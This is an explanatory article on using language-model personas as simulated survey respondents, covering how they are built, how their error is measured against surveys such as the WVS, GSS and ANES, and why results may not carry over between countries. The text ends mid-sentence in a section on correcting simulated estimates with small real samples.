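# Simulated populations and real surveys: why AI personas that work in one country can fail in another

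## How simulated populations are built and compared with surveys

A simulated population is a set of computer-generated respondents that stand in for the people who answer a survey. A researcher describes a person to a language model (say, a 34-year-old nurse in Nairobi who goes to church every week), has the model answer a survey question as that person would, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. The description is called a persona, and the model answering under it is called a simulated respondent, also known as a "synthetic respondent" or "silicon sample". Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the method known in 2023 with a study of American survey data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) lists some current users: product teams ranking features, marketers testing messages, and policy analysts who want to know how the public might react to a plan. The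 method is attractive because a few minutes of computing can replace a survey that takes months and thousands of dollars.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the results. Some think simulated answers predict real ones well enough to be useful, some think they do so only after calibration (adjustment with real survey data from the same population), and some think they should not replace people at all. They disagree partly because "simulated respondent" can mean several different things, and because a simulation can do well on one measure of error and badly on another.

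A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word comes next. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, usually with some randomness, and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of simulations built on language models, raises this as a difficulty. The model's answers about what nurses in Nairobi think come from patterns in text written by or about such people, not from a record of their views.

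### From persona to percentage

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, used one of the simplest procedures. They began with a 2020 American election survey of 5,441 people and calculated how the sample divided on eight attributes: race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing, and whether the person discusses politics with family and friends. For each simulated respondent, they drew a value for every attribute at random, in proportion to its share in the survey. They turned these values into a short first-person self-description, added a question about the presidential vote, and sent both to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. They cut off each reply after two tokens (pieces of words) and counted "Joe", "Biden" and "a Democratic" all as votes for Joe Biden. They repeated this until they had as many answers as the real survey. In ten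 repetitions of the whole simulation, Biden got between 56.6% and 58.0%, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents.

Every step involves a choice that can move the result. Drawing the attributes separately, for instance, ignores the way they hang together, so that conservative Democrats turn up more often than they should. The alternative is to copy whole people. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, took eight attributes from each real American record in a values survey and simply left out a clause where the record had a gap. (Copying isn't automatically better. When Sun and colleagues made one persona per real voter, Biden's share came out at 55.6%, further off than any of their random draws.)

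The form of the question matters too. Chen and colleagues found that asking for a probability for each option came much closer to the real spread of opinion than demanding one answer. Some researchers ask one question at a time, while others, as in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), put all of a respondent's questions into a single prompt, so the model has its earlier answers in view when it writes the later ones. Some output is unusable. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to return a valid set of probabilities 85% of the time. Whether researchers drop such replies, ask again or count them as wrong affects the score.

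A careful study also asks the same questions without a persona, to check whether the persona has any effect. When Taday Morocho and colleagues ran this control, Llama-2-13B matched the real answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one, while Qwen3-4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would get 27.3%. Both models are small and well behind current ones, so these results support running the control more than they support a general conclusion about personas.

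### Four ways to build a respondent

The simplest personas use only demographics, such as age, sex, education, region and perhaps party. Sun and colleagues' voters are built this way. The most minimal version, one of the methods that *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared across countries, specifies only that the respondent was born in a given country and lives there now. Anyone with census tables can make demographic personas for almost any population, which is why they are popular.

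Other researchers add an invented life story. Chae and colleagues tested two methods, each with 300 simulated respondents per country. One takes a one-line character sketch from PersonaHub, a large public collection, assigns the character to a country and has a model expand the sketch into a full profile. The other draws personality traits, beliefs, social ties and habits from a fixed list and fits them into a written template. The added detail isn't evidence about real people, even though it makes the personas read like them. The second method also uses the same list for every country, including for beliefs and habits, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this may make countries look more alike than they are.

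A digital twin starts from one real person's own answers or interview. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built theirs from the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly. They used answers from before 2023 to make each persona and later answers from the same person to test it, with 500 people per task. The simplest persona had 34 background facts and no past answers, which made it a demographic persona based on a real person. Richer versions added a profile of up to 1,500 words, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the person's survey history, and then the past answers most closely related to the questions being asked. On one of the two tasks, with GPT-5.4 also answering the questions, the share of exact matches rose modestly, from 50.7% with background facts to 53.1% with the fullest persona.

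It is still unclear how much history a twin needs, and in what form. *Structuring Survey Histories* compares profiles with a raw transcript of the person's earlier answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares agents given only demographic details with agents given about 175 answers each from SHARE, a survey of older Europeans, to test whether the real answers make the simulation more faithful. A drawback of all twins is that someone has to survey the real people first.

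In generative agent societies, the simulated respondents also interact and change over time. According to Larooij and Törnberg, each agent usually has a persona, a memory that stores and retrieves what has happened to it, often a planning module, and some way of exchanging messages with the others. The agents may read news or hear of a new policy, discuss it and change their views, while the researcher tracks how opinion moves. VacSim, a simulated society for studying vaccine hesitancy, is one example. Such a model needs more checking than a simulated poll, because both the starting opinions and the way they change can be wrong. Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies check only whether the behaviour looks plausible.

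### The surveys used as benchmarks

A benchmark survey is a survey of real people against which researchers compare simulated answers. Most comparisons use one of a few large academic surveys. The World Values Survey (WVS) has covered social, political, economic and religious values in successive waves since 1981, in over 120 countries according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. The General Social Survey (GSS) has tracked the attitudes of American adults since 1972, and its topics include civil liberties, crime, morality and national spending, according to NORC's *About the GSS*. The American National Election Studies (ANES), the source of Sun and colleagues' voters, has surveyed citizens before and after every presidential election since 1948, according to the Center for Political Studies. Its *2024 Time Series Study* includes 5,521 interviews from before the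 election and 4,964 repeat interviews from after it.

Only the World Values Survey (WVS) allows comparison across many countries with one questionnaire. Its seventh wave set an effective sample of 1,200 people per country, or 1,000 in countries of under two million. A random sample of 1,200 has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so a simulation that differs from the survey result by two points in one country may not be wrong.

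### Measuring the error

Suppose a survey asks whether to close city centres to cars, in a country where half of the adults are under 50. The table gives the real answers and those of two simulations, as percentages for support, undecided and oppose.

| | Real survey | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 70 / 10 / 20 | 55 / 10 / 35 | 85 / 10 / 5 |
| 50 and over | 30 / 10 / 60 | 45 / 10 / 45 | 15 / 10 / 75 |
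| Whole country | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50 / 10 / 40 |

The simplest measure is the average error in percentage points, which is the absolute difference between the real and simulated shares for each option, averaged over the options and then over the questions if there are several. For the whole country, this error is zero in both simulations. Within each age group, the error, called the subgroup error, is 10 points, because support and opposition are each off by 15 points and the undecided share is correct. Here the two groups' errors are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel when the groups are combined.

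Simulation A also understates the difference between age groups, while simulation B overstates it. Support differs by 40 points between the real age groups, but by 10 in simulation A, which is flattening, and by 70 in simulation B, which is caricature. Either simulation would mislead a campaign that wanted to know whether older voters need a separate message, and the national total would not reveal the error. Chen and colleagues express such gaps as the share of variation in answers that group membership explains. If support counts as 1, undecided as 0 and opposition as −1, age explains 18% of the variation among the real people in the table, 1% in simulation A and 55% in simulation B.

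Sun and colleagues' simulation matched the overall vote closely, but its errors were larger and uneven when they simulated separate groups on other topics. They measured error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It averaged 0.0004 for the overall vote. On ten other topics, including gun regulation, refugees and gay marriage, it averaged 0.25 for white Americans and 0.63 for Black Americans.

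Most recent studies prefer a relative of that measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If $p_i$ is the share of real people who choose option $i$, and $q_i$ the simulated share, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is calculated by averaging the two distributions, measuring how far each one lies from that average, and taking the mean of the two results. An option that nobody chooses in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's distance from the average. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no chosen option in common.

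For the under-50s in simulation A, the averaged shares $m_i$ are 62.5%, 10% and 27.5%, and the JSD is 0.021. In simulation B, support is again off by 15 points, but the JSD is 0.040 because the same shift raises it more when it nearly empties an option. Chen and colleagues got values between 0.011 and 0.023 on the GSS with their probability prompt and describe this as essentially the human distribution. That may be true on average, but on a three-option question even a JSD as small as 0.021 can mean that 15 in every 100 people are assigned to the wrong option. Jia and colleagues report the square root of the JSD, which would turn 0.021 into about 0.15, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with Chen and colleagues'.

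The JSD also doesn't account for the order of the options, as Chae and colleagues point out. Moving ten people from "strongly agree" to "agree" can change the JSD as much as moving them to "strongly disagree". So for ordered scales, researchers often add the Wasserstein (or earth-mover's) distance, which measures how far along the scale answers would have to move for the two distributions to match.

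Accuracy for individuals is the share of real people whose own answer the simulation reproduces, which the comparisons above don't measure. It requires a simulated respondent for each real one. A third simulation could get the percentages in both age groups exactly right but assign the answers at random within each group. Its JSD would be zero, but it would match individuals' answers only half of the time. A rule that predicts "support" for everyone under 50 and "oppose" for everyone else would be right for 65% of people, but its results would include no undecided citizens.

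Chen and colleagues score every model against a more refined rule of that kind, a lookup table of how real people with the same demographics answered. They build the table from one half of the survey and test it on the other half. Their WVS results show that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for probabilities, had a JSD of only 0.037, yet its top guess was right for 27.7% of people, compared with 38.8% for the table. Jia and colleagues leave such tables out of their own comparison because a table needs real survey answers, which the simulation is supposed to replace. That is a fair practical objection, but anyone who wants to know whether a model adds anything to plain demographics still needs to make the comparison at least once, on a question with real answers.

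### Four kinds of generalisation

People mostly want simulations for cases where no survey exists, so a good score on an existing survey is useful only if the method is also accurate in those cases. The generalisation gap is the extra error a method makes in a new setting. If a method has an average error of 4 points where its designers tested it and 9 points in the new setting, the gap is 5 points.

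The new setting may be a new set of questions, as in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). The researchers chose their method's settings on one survey and then applied them to two others, including the GSS, changing only a phrase that names the topic. On the GSS, their personas still had smaller errors than the rival methods with both models they tried, though the questions differed from those in the first survey in subject, format and decade.

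A method may also be applied to new groups of people. Surveys reach some groups poorly, so the survey data used to train a model may include few or none of their answers. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reports good results in the European Social Survey even for combinations of background traits that were absent from the training data.

Predicting surveys from later dates is a separate problem, because public opinion keeps changing after a model's training text ends. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses yearly surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025 (2020 is missing) and compares the fit before and after each model's cut-off. It includes GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, because its training text ends in 2021. Jia and colleagues' Dutch twins also had to predict later answers from earlier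 ones, but the models were newer than the answers, so that test concerns change in a person rather than recent events missing from a model's training text.

Researchers who test a method in one country often warn that it may fail in another, as Taday Morocho and colleagues do about their American results and Jia and colleagues do about their Dutch ones. *Distribution Shift Alignment* does include a test on countries outside the training data, and its method beat the alternatives there.

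Changing the country also changes the language of the questionnaire, habits of answering (some populations avoid the ends of a scale), the make-up of the sample, and often the date. The seventh wave of the WVS ran from 2017 to 2022, and the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice lists its Indian data under 2023, so a comparison of India with another country can also be a comparison across several years. Chae and colleagues caution that such differences may account for part of what looks like culture. These differences may also account for part of a simulation's errors abroad, so a larger error in a new country doesn't by itself show that the model misrepresents the people who live there.

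## The case that simulated respondents can predict real people

Supporters of simulated respondents argue that a language model has learned the views of many different groups from its training text, and that a good persona brings out the right ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues made this argument about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They found that GPT-3 had many biases, for and against the same groups, and that the persona determined which of them appeared. Answering as a strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as socialists and atheists, and as a strong Democrat it described Republicans as ignorant and racist. A researcher who wants to imitate both voters needs a model that can produce both answers, although most discussions of bias in language models had treated it as a single lean that engineers should reduce.

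### Predicting how groups vote

Argyle and colleagues' term for what such a model needs is algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which ideas, attitudes and social background go together in the model as they do in real groups of people. They proposed four criteria:

- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out the persona's background and attitudes from the answers.
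- The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They set no numerical thresholds. A researcher has to look for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups, and do it again for each new subject.

Even a model with high fidelity won't give a correct national figure by itself, because the people who write on the internet aren't a cross-section of the public. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of backgrounds from a representative survey and used the model only to predict how people of each background vote:

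$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

Here $V$ is the vote and $B$ is a background. The survey supplies $P(B)$ and the model supplies $P(V\mid B)$. Using the survey's $P(B)$ corrects for having the wrong mix of people, but if the model is wrong about how young churchgoers vote, for example, that error stays in the total.

In one test, real Americans and respondents simulated by GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Argyle and colleagues then hired 2,873 people to rate the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The raters judged the two sets to be human-written about equally often, at 61.7% for the human lists and 61.2% for GPT-3's. They also guessed whether each writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, and were right a little more often for the human lists (60.1%) than for GPT-3's (52.8%).

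Another test used ANES data from three presidential elections. For each real respondent, the researchers wrote a persona with up to ten attributes and recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete "I voted for" with the Republican's name. The table shows the average probability, the real Republican share, and how often the candidate GPT-3 rated more likely was the one the person had voted for.

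| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the last row is a real prediction. It has the best match for individuals but the worst national total, which is off by six points. That would be a large error for a poll.

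The personas included party and ideology, which account for much of the accuracy. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans in each of the three years, but only 59%, 62% and 53% of independents, where a coin toss would match about half. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard for anyone to predict, since they know and care less about politics and feel more torn between the candidates. But they are also the voters a campaign would most like to know about.

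In the most demanding test, which went beyond votes, the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and asked for the twelfth. They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated and real figures differed by an average of only 0.026, although positive and negative differences can cancel in that average.

### Predicting individuals

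In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) set out to simulate particular people, which Argyle and colleagues hadn't claimed GPT-3 could do. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. Its script came from an earlier research project and ranged from the person's life story to their views on current issues. The participants then answered the GSS and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To build each agent, the researchers put the person's whole interview transcript into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

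The study is best known for the finding that its agents were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, which the team repeated in a policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025). (HAI is Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.) This doesn't mean that the agents got 85% of the answers right. The figure is a ratio:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of answers the agent matches}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

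For a later revision, Park and colleagues removed 27 GSS questions that closely resembled questions in the interview. On the remaining 150, the agents matched 65.7% of participants' answers. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again, which gives the agents a normalised accuracy of 83%.

Dividing in this way is reasonable, because no method can reliably predict an answer that the person changes within two weeks. But it also makes weak methods look better than they are. Random guessing would be right 30% of the time on these questions but would score 38%. Personas given only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 74%, so the useful comparison is between 74% and 83%.

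In November 2026 Park and colleagues released a new version under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They reran the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the numbers went up. (The normalised figures for Opus 5.5 below are the matched answers divided by 79.5%.)

| Information in the prompt | Normalised accuracy, GPT-4o | Normalised accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Answers matched, Opus 5.5 |
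|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and ideology | 74% | 76% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 83% | 87% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% | 92% | 72.8% |

The newer model gained six points when it had both the interview and the survey answers, but only two when it had demographics. On this evidence, better models mostly help researchers who already have detailed information about real people, although supporters of the method often expect better models to solve its problems.

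The new version also tests whether an agent represents its own person or just a typical American. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each agent with a generic model that had no information about the person. The demographic agents matched the generic model 75% of the time and their own person only 61% of the time. Agents given the interview and survey answers matched their own person more often (73%) than the generic model (64%). This is probably the best evidence so far that a digital twin can capture something specific to one person.

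Part of the gain comes from simple retrieval. The transcripts contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the scored questions, even after the removal of near-duplicates. For about four in ten, they contain clues to the answer. For example, if a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work.

Detailed personas also made accuracy more even across political groups. The gap between the ideological groups the model predicted best and worst was 7.9 points with demographics and 5.2 points with the interview and survey answers. The gap in people's own consistency was also 5.2 points.

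The economic games are the main exception. Park and colleagues put each choice on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the fullest persona. Predicting the sample average for everybody would have given an error of 0.28. The simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money, and the interviews did not change this. People's descriptions of themselves seem to predict their other survey answers better than they predict what people do with money.

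Several of the researchers, including Park, have since founded or taken stakes in companies that sell simulations. They collected the data and did the first analyses before those companies existed, but the 2026 revision came after they were founded.

A separate group of Americans gave similar results without any interviews. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 people 500 questions over four waves, which took each person about two and a half hours. The questions cover personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and willingness to pay for products, and include several classic experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from these data were about 72% accurate, or 88% of the rate at which participants agreed with their own answers. The dataset is public, and Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*,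 later used it to identify five distortions in such twins.

### Predicting the effect of a message

Many users want to know which of several messages would change a view most, and don't need to know how many people hold it. A simulation can do well at comparing messages while doing badly as a poll.

Suppose 40% of real people support a new tax when they have seen no message about it, 46% after message A and 42% after message B. A simulation gives 60%, 72% and 64%. Each figure is at least 20 points too high, but the simulation correctly shows that A raises support three times as much as B. An error that adds the same amount to every figure disappears when the researcher subtracts one figure from another. The simulated effects are still twice too large, at 12 and 4 points instead of 6 and 2. This doesn't lower the correlation between simulated and real effects, because a correlation only measures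 whether larger simulated effects go with larger real ones.

The opposite can also happen. A model that put support at exactly 40%, but whose answers didn't change in response to either message, would work very well as a poll without helping the campaign. So good results on one task are weak evidence about the other.

The largest test of this kind is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the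 measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

GPT-4 could have predicted the results well because its training text included them. To test this, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted before that text ended, and the correlation remained high. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well.

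Two other studies support this conclusion. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. The difference between the two models is a good reason not to judge the method by old models. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 take part in 154 psychology experiments from leading journals, and it reproduced 76% of the main effects.

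The predicted effects are too large, though. Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who commented on the *Nature* study, puts GPT-4's estimates at around twice the real size. The typical overestimate in Park and colleagues' five experiments was larger, at 8.2 times with demographic personas and 4.9 times with the fullest ones, even with Opus 5.5. Park and colleagues measured effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If simulated people answer too much alike, the spread is too small and $d$ comes out too large, even when the difference is correct. Since the overestimate varies this much, halving every simulated effect wouldn't reliably correct it. The simulations predicted the ranking of the effects better than their size, with a correlation of 0.92 for the fullest personas, but five experiments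 are very few for a correlation.

A high correlation across 70 experiments also doesn't guarantee that a model can choose well between ten versions of one message. Some of the correlation may come from distinguishing topics on which people are easily influenced from topics on which they aren't. Megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, are closer to the practical problem. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined 15 of them, with 606 effects, and found lower correlations than in the main archive. Pooled expert forecasts did no better than the model. According to Bickley, the study also found that combining the model's forecasts with human ones gave better predictions than either alone, which suggests that the model and the forecasters each pick up something the other misses.

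### Cost, speed and pilot studies

Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for their word-list study. Real surveys cost far more, and falling response rates have made good samples harder to get. Simulations can also address questions that have no survey yet. Stanford HAI's brief mentions reactions to new public health messages, product launches and economic or political shocks, but adds that agents aren't yet reliable enough for this. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Jacy Anthis, a supporter of simulations, says society now changes so quickly that social science needs such tools to keep up.

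The cheapest simulations are also the least accurate. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all, which is worthwhile only if researchers use the same agents for many questions. Shorter interviews might reduce the cost. When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the agents still matched 67.1% of answers, compared with 69.4% for the full text. The topics an interview covers matter more than its length. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would help little with questions about exercise.

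The best-supported use of simulated respondents is in pilot studies. Argyle and colleagues suggest using them to try out question wordings, choose between measures and look for relationships worth studying before any real person takes part. A wrong answer at this stage does little harm, because the real study will correct it. Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archive to assess simulated respondents for pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying published effects worth trying to replicate.

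Using a simulated pilot to decide how many people to recruit is risky. The sample a study needs is proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the effect size, so a researcher who expects an effect twice its real size will recruit a quarter of the people required. If the effect is overestimated 4.9 times, the study would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

### Who took part in these tests

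The main results all come from Americans: the ANES voters, Park and colleagues' 1,052 participants, the 2,058 in Twin-2K-500 and the samples in Ashokkumar and colleagues' 70 experiments. Some Americans are also better covered than others. Only 2.3% of Park and colleagues' participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted experiments somewhat more accurately for white and Republican samples. In one test outside the US, with Jia and colleagues' Dutch twins, richer personas brought only a modest gain. Park and colleagues worked entirely in English and do not settle whether interviews and survey answers would help as much in other languages and cultures.

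## The case that local survey data can close the gap

Researchers who hold the middle view accept that raw simulated answers are biased and propose to correct them with real answers from the population they want to simulate. Fine-tuning uses real answers to train the model further, survey-based personas put them into the prompt, and rectification uses a small sample of real people to adjust the final estimate. These methods differ in how much local data they need, and above all in whether someone must have asked local people the exact question the researcher is studying.

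### Training a model on survey results

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on results from the seventh wave of the WVS. Each training example named a country and gave a question with lettered options. In Andorra, for instance, 15% of people were very interested in politics, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each letter and adjusted the model to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real shares:

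$$\text{Loss}=\sum_i P_{\text{human}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(i)}{P_{\text{model}}(i)}$$

The loss is very large when the model gives almost no probability to an option that many people chose.

The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions. Cao and colleagues held back eight African countries, 11 medium-income countries (two of which are also among the eight), and a block of questions that includes political interest, protest and forms of government. The table gives the JSD for one of the models, Llama3-8B-Instruct. For the last column, the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a random one to see how much the model relied on knowing the country.

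| Test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.350 | 0.119 | 0.174 |
| Medium-income countries, familiar questions | 0.343 | 0.110 | 0.167 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.415 | 0.223 | 0.244 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.249 |
| Medium-income countries, new questions | 0.416 | 0.216 | 0.236 |

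The training generalized better to new countries than to new questions. It is therefore more useful for filling in a country missing from an international survey than for predicting answers to a question that nobody has asked anywhere. The training also carried over to a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, though with larger errors. For the medium-income countries, the JSD fell from 0.387 to 0.245.

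The last column is a reason for caution. Averaged over the five tests, training reduced the JSD by 0.210, and 0.173 of that reduction remained when the prompt named the wrong country. So the model mostly learned general features of survey answers, such as how widely they spread over the options, and much less about how countries differ. It did learn something about countries, since naming the right one lowered the JSD by 0.037 after training and only 0.014 before. But this benefit was about half as large on new questions as on familiar ones.

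These are small models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well perform better before fine-tuning. In the study, larger models weren't clearly better after fine-tuning. All the models also made countries look more alike than they are. Cao and colleagues advise against relying on such simulations yet, with or without fine-tuning.

### Building personas from real answers

A researcher who can't retrain a model can still give it better personas. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) argue that personas should describe people's values directly, because age, sex and education are only indirect clues to them. They took ten WVS questions that political scientists use to place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival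 to self-expression values.

To simulate Moldova, the researchers drew real respondents from the Moldovan survey and turned each of their ten answers into a sentence beginning with "You". The model then answered new questions under each persona, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to the options. A model told that someone disapproves of homosexuality tends to make that person conservative about everything, so personas had smaller errors when their sentences discouraged such inferences.

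Abels and colleagues tested 12 models on 35 other WVS questions in ten countries. Nine of the countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, lie at the edges of the cultural map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. They compared value personas with prompts that had the model answer as a typical human, as a typical person from the country, or as a demographic persona. Value personas came closest to the real national averages for most combinations of model and country. They helped most in countries such as Ghana, which probably appear less in the models' training text, and this narrowed the gap in accuracy between those countries and the UK. Most of the improvement came from the first few personas, which suggests that the method doesn't need a large sample of real people.

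The simulated answers were still much too similar to one another. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the options, and VacSim's designers also adjust it. But on an ordered scale this moves the average as well. Suppose a model gives 4%, 32% and 64% to the options 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2.60. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the shares to 13%, 36% and 51%, and the average falls to 2.38. Abels and colleagues add a second factor that restores the average:

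$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is the option's number on the scale, $T$ is the temperature and $\beta$ is set to keep the average unchanged. In the example, the shares become 6%, 28% and 66%, which are more spread out than the original but still average 2.60. The researchers chose the temperature for each question using real answers to the other questions, and the adjusted distributions were much closer to the human ones. The adjustment corrects only the spread, so any error in the model's average remains.

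Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, asked how much the source of the persona data matters. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from Americans' film reviews, shopping histories and answers to various surveys. For each demographic group, they used 30 personas to predict the group's answers to a target survey. They compared these predictions with a baseline from a prompt containing a single fact, such as "You are Male".

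Error here is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the two distributions to match. On the GSS, the single fact gave an error of 15.1%. Personas from shopping histories gave 16.3%, and those from film reviews gave 16.9%, the same as a prompt with no information about the person. This was partly because the model had to guess each shopper's or reviewer's demographics and often put people in the wrong group. Using the true demographics to assign personas reduced the error in most cases. With personas from another opinion survey, for example, it fell from 16.7% to 15.4%, still slightly worse than the single fact.

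Personas consistently beat the single fact only when they came from the target survey itself and included true demographics. Lee and colleagues built them from 80% of the GSS questions and predicted the other 20%, using three different splits of the questions. The errors were 11.1%, 13.9% and 15.3%, compared with 13.1%, 14.7% and 16.9% for the single fact. The average improvement was about 1.5 percentage points, which is small given that people had to answer four-fifths of the questionnaire first, although small groups gained more than large ones.

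These results are compatible with those of Abels and colleagues, though they look less encouraging. Lee and colleagues studied only Americans, whom language models already represent comparatively well, so even with a simple prompt there was less error for survey data to correct. If that explains the difference, local data are most useful in countries where they are scarce.

In both studies, the successful personas came from people who had answered the same survey that supplied the test questions. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports a test in which models received real people's answers to one questionnaire and filled in another. The researchers then checked whether answers to the two were related as strongly as they are among real people. The simulated relationships followed the real ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 to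 0.73 in three model families. However, the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures, so a team that switches to a newer model should repeat its checks against real data.

### Correcting the estimate with a small sample

Rectification starts from the assumption that the simulation is wrong and measures by how much. The researcher simulates a large population, interviews a small random sample of real people, and also has the model predict the answers of those same people. The average difference between their real and predicted answers is an estimate of the model's bias. Adding it to the simulated average gives the corrected result. (Statisticians developed the general technique as "prediction-powered inference". Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call the approach "statistical calibration".)

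Suppose a simulation of a whole country predicts that 80% of people would accept a new vaccine. Interviewers then ask 200 people, and 55% say they would accept it. The model had predicted 78% for those same 200 people, which was 23 points too high. Subtracting 23 points from the national prediction of 80% gives a corrected estimate of 57%. This is two points above the interview result because the model's prediction was two points lower for the 200 people than for the whole country, which suggests that the sample contained a few too many reluctant people.

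Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a more general formula:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\,\hat y_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\lambda\,\hat y_j\right)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the simulated population, $n$ is the number of people interviewed, $y$ is a real answer and $\hat y$ is a simulated one. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the formula gives the calculation above, while at 0 the simulation drops out and the estimate is the interview result, 55%. Weights in between give estimates between those two results.

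The choice of weight depends on the variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one random sample to the next:

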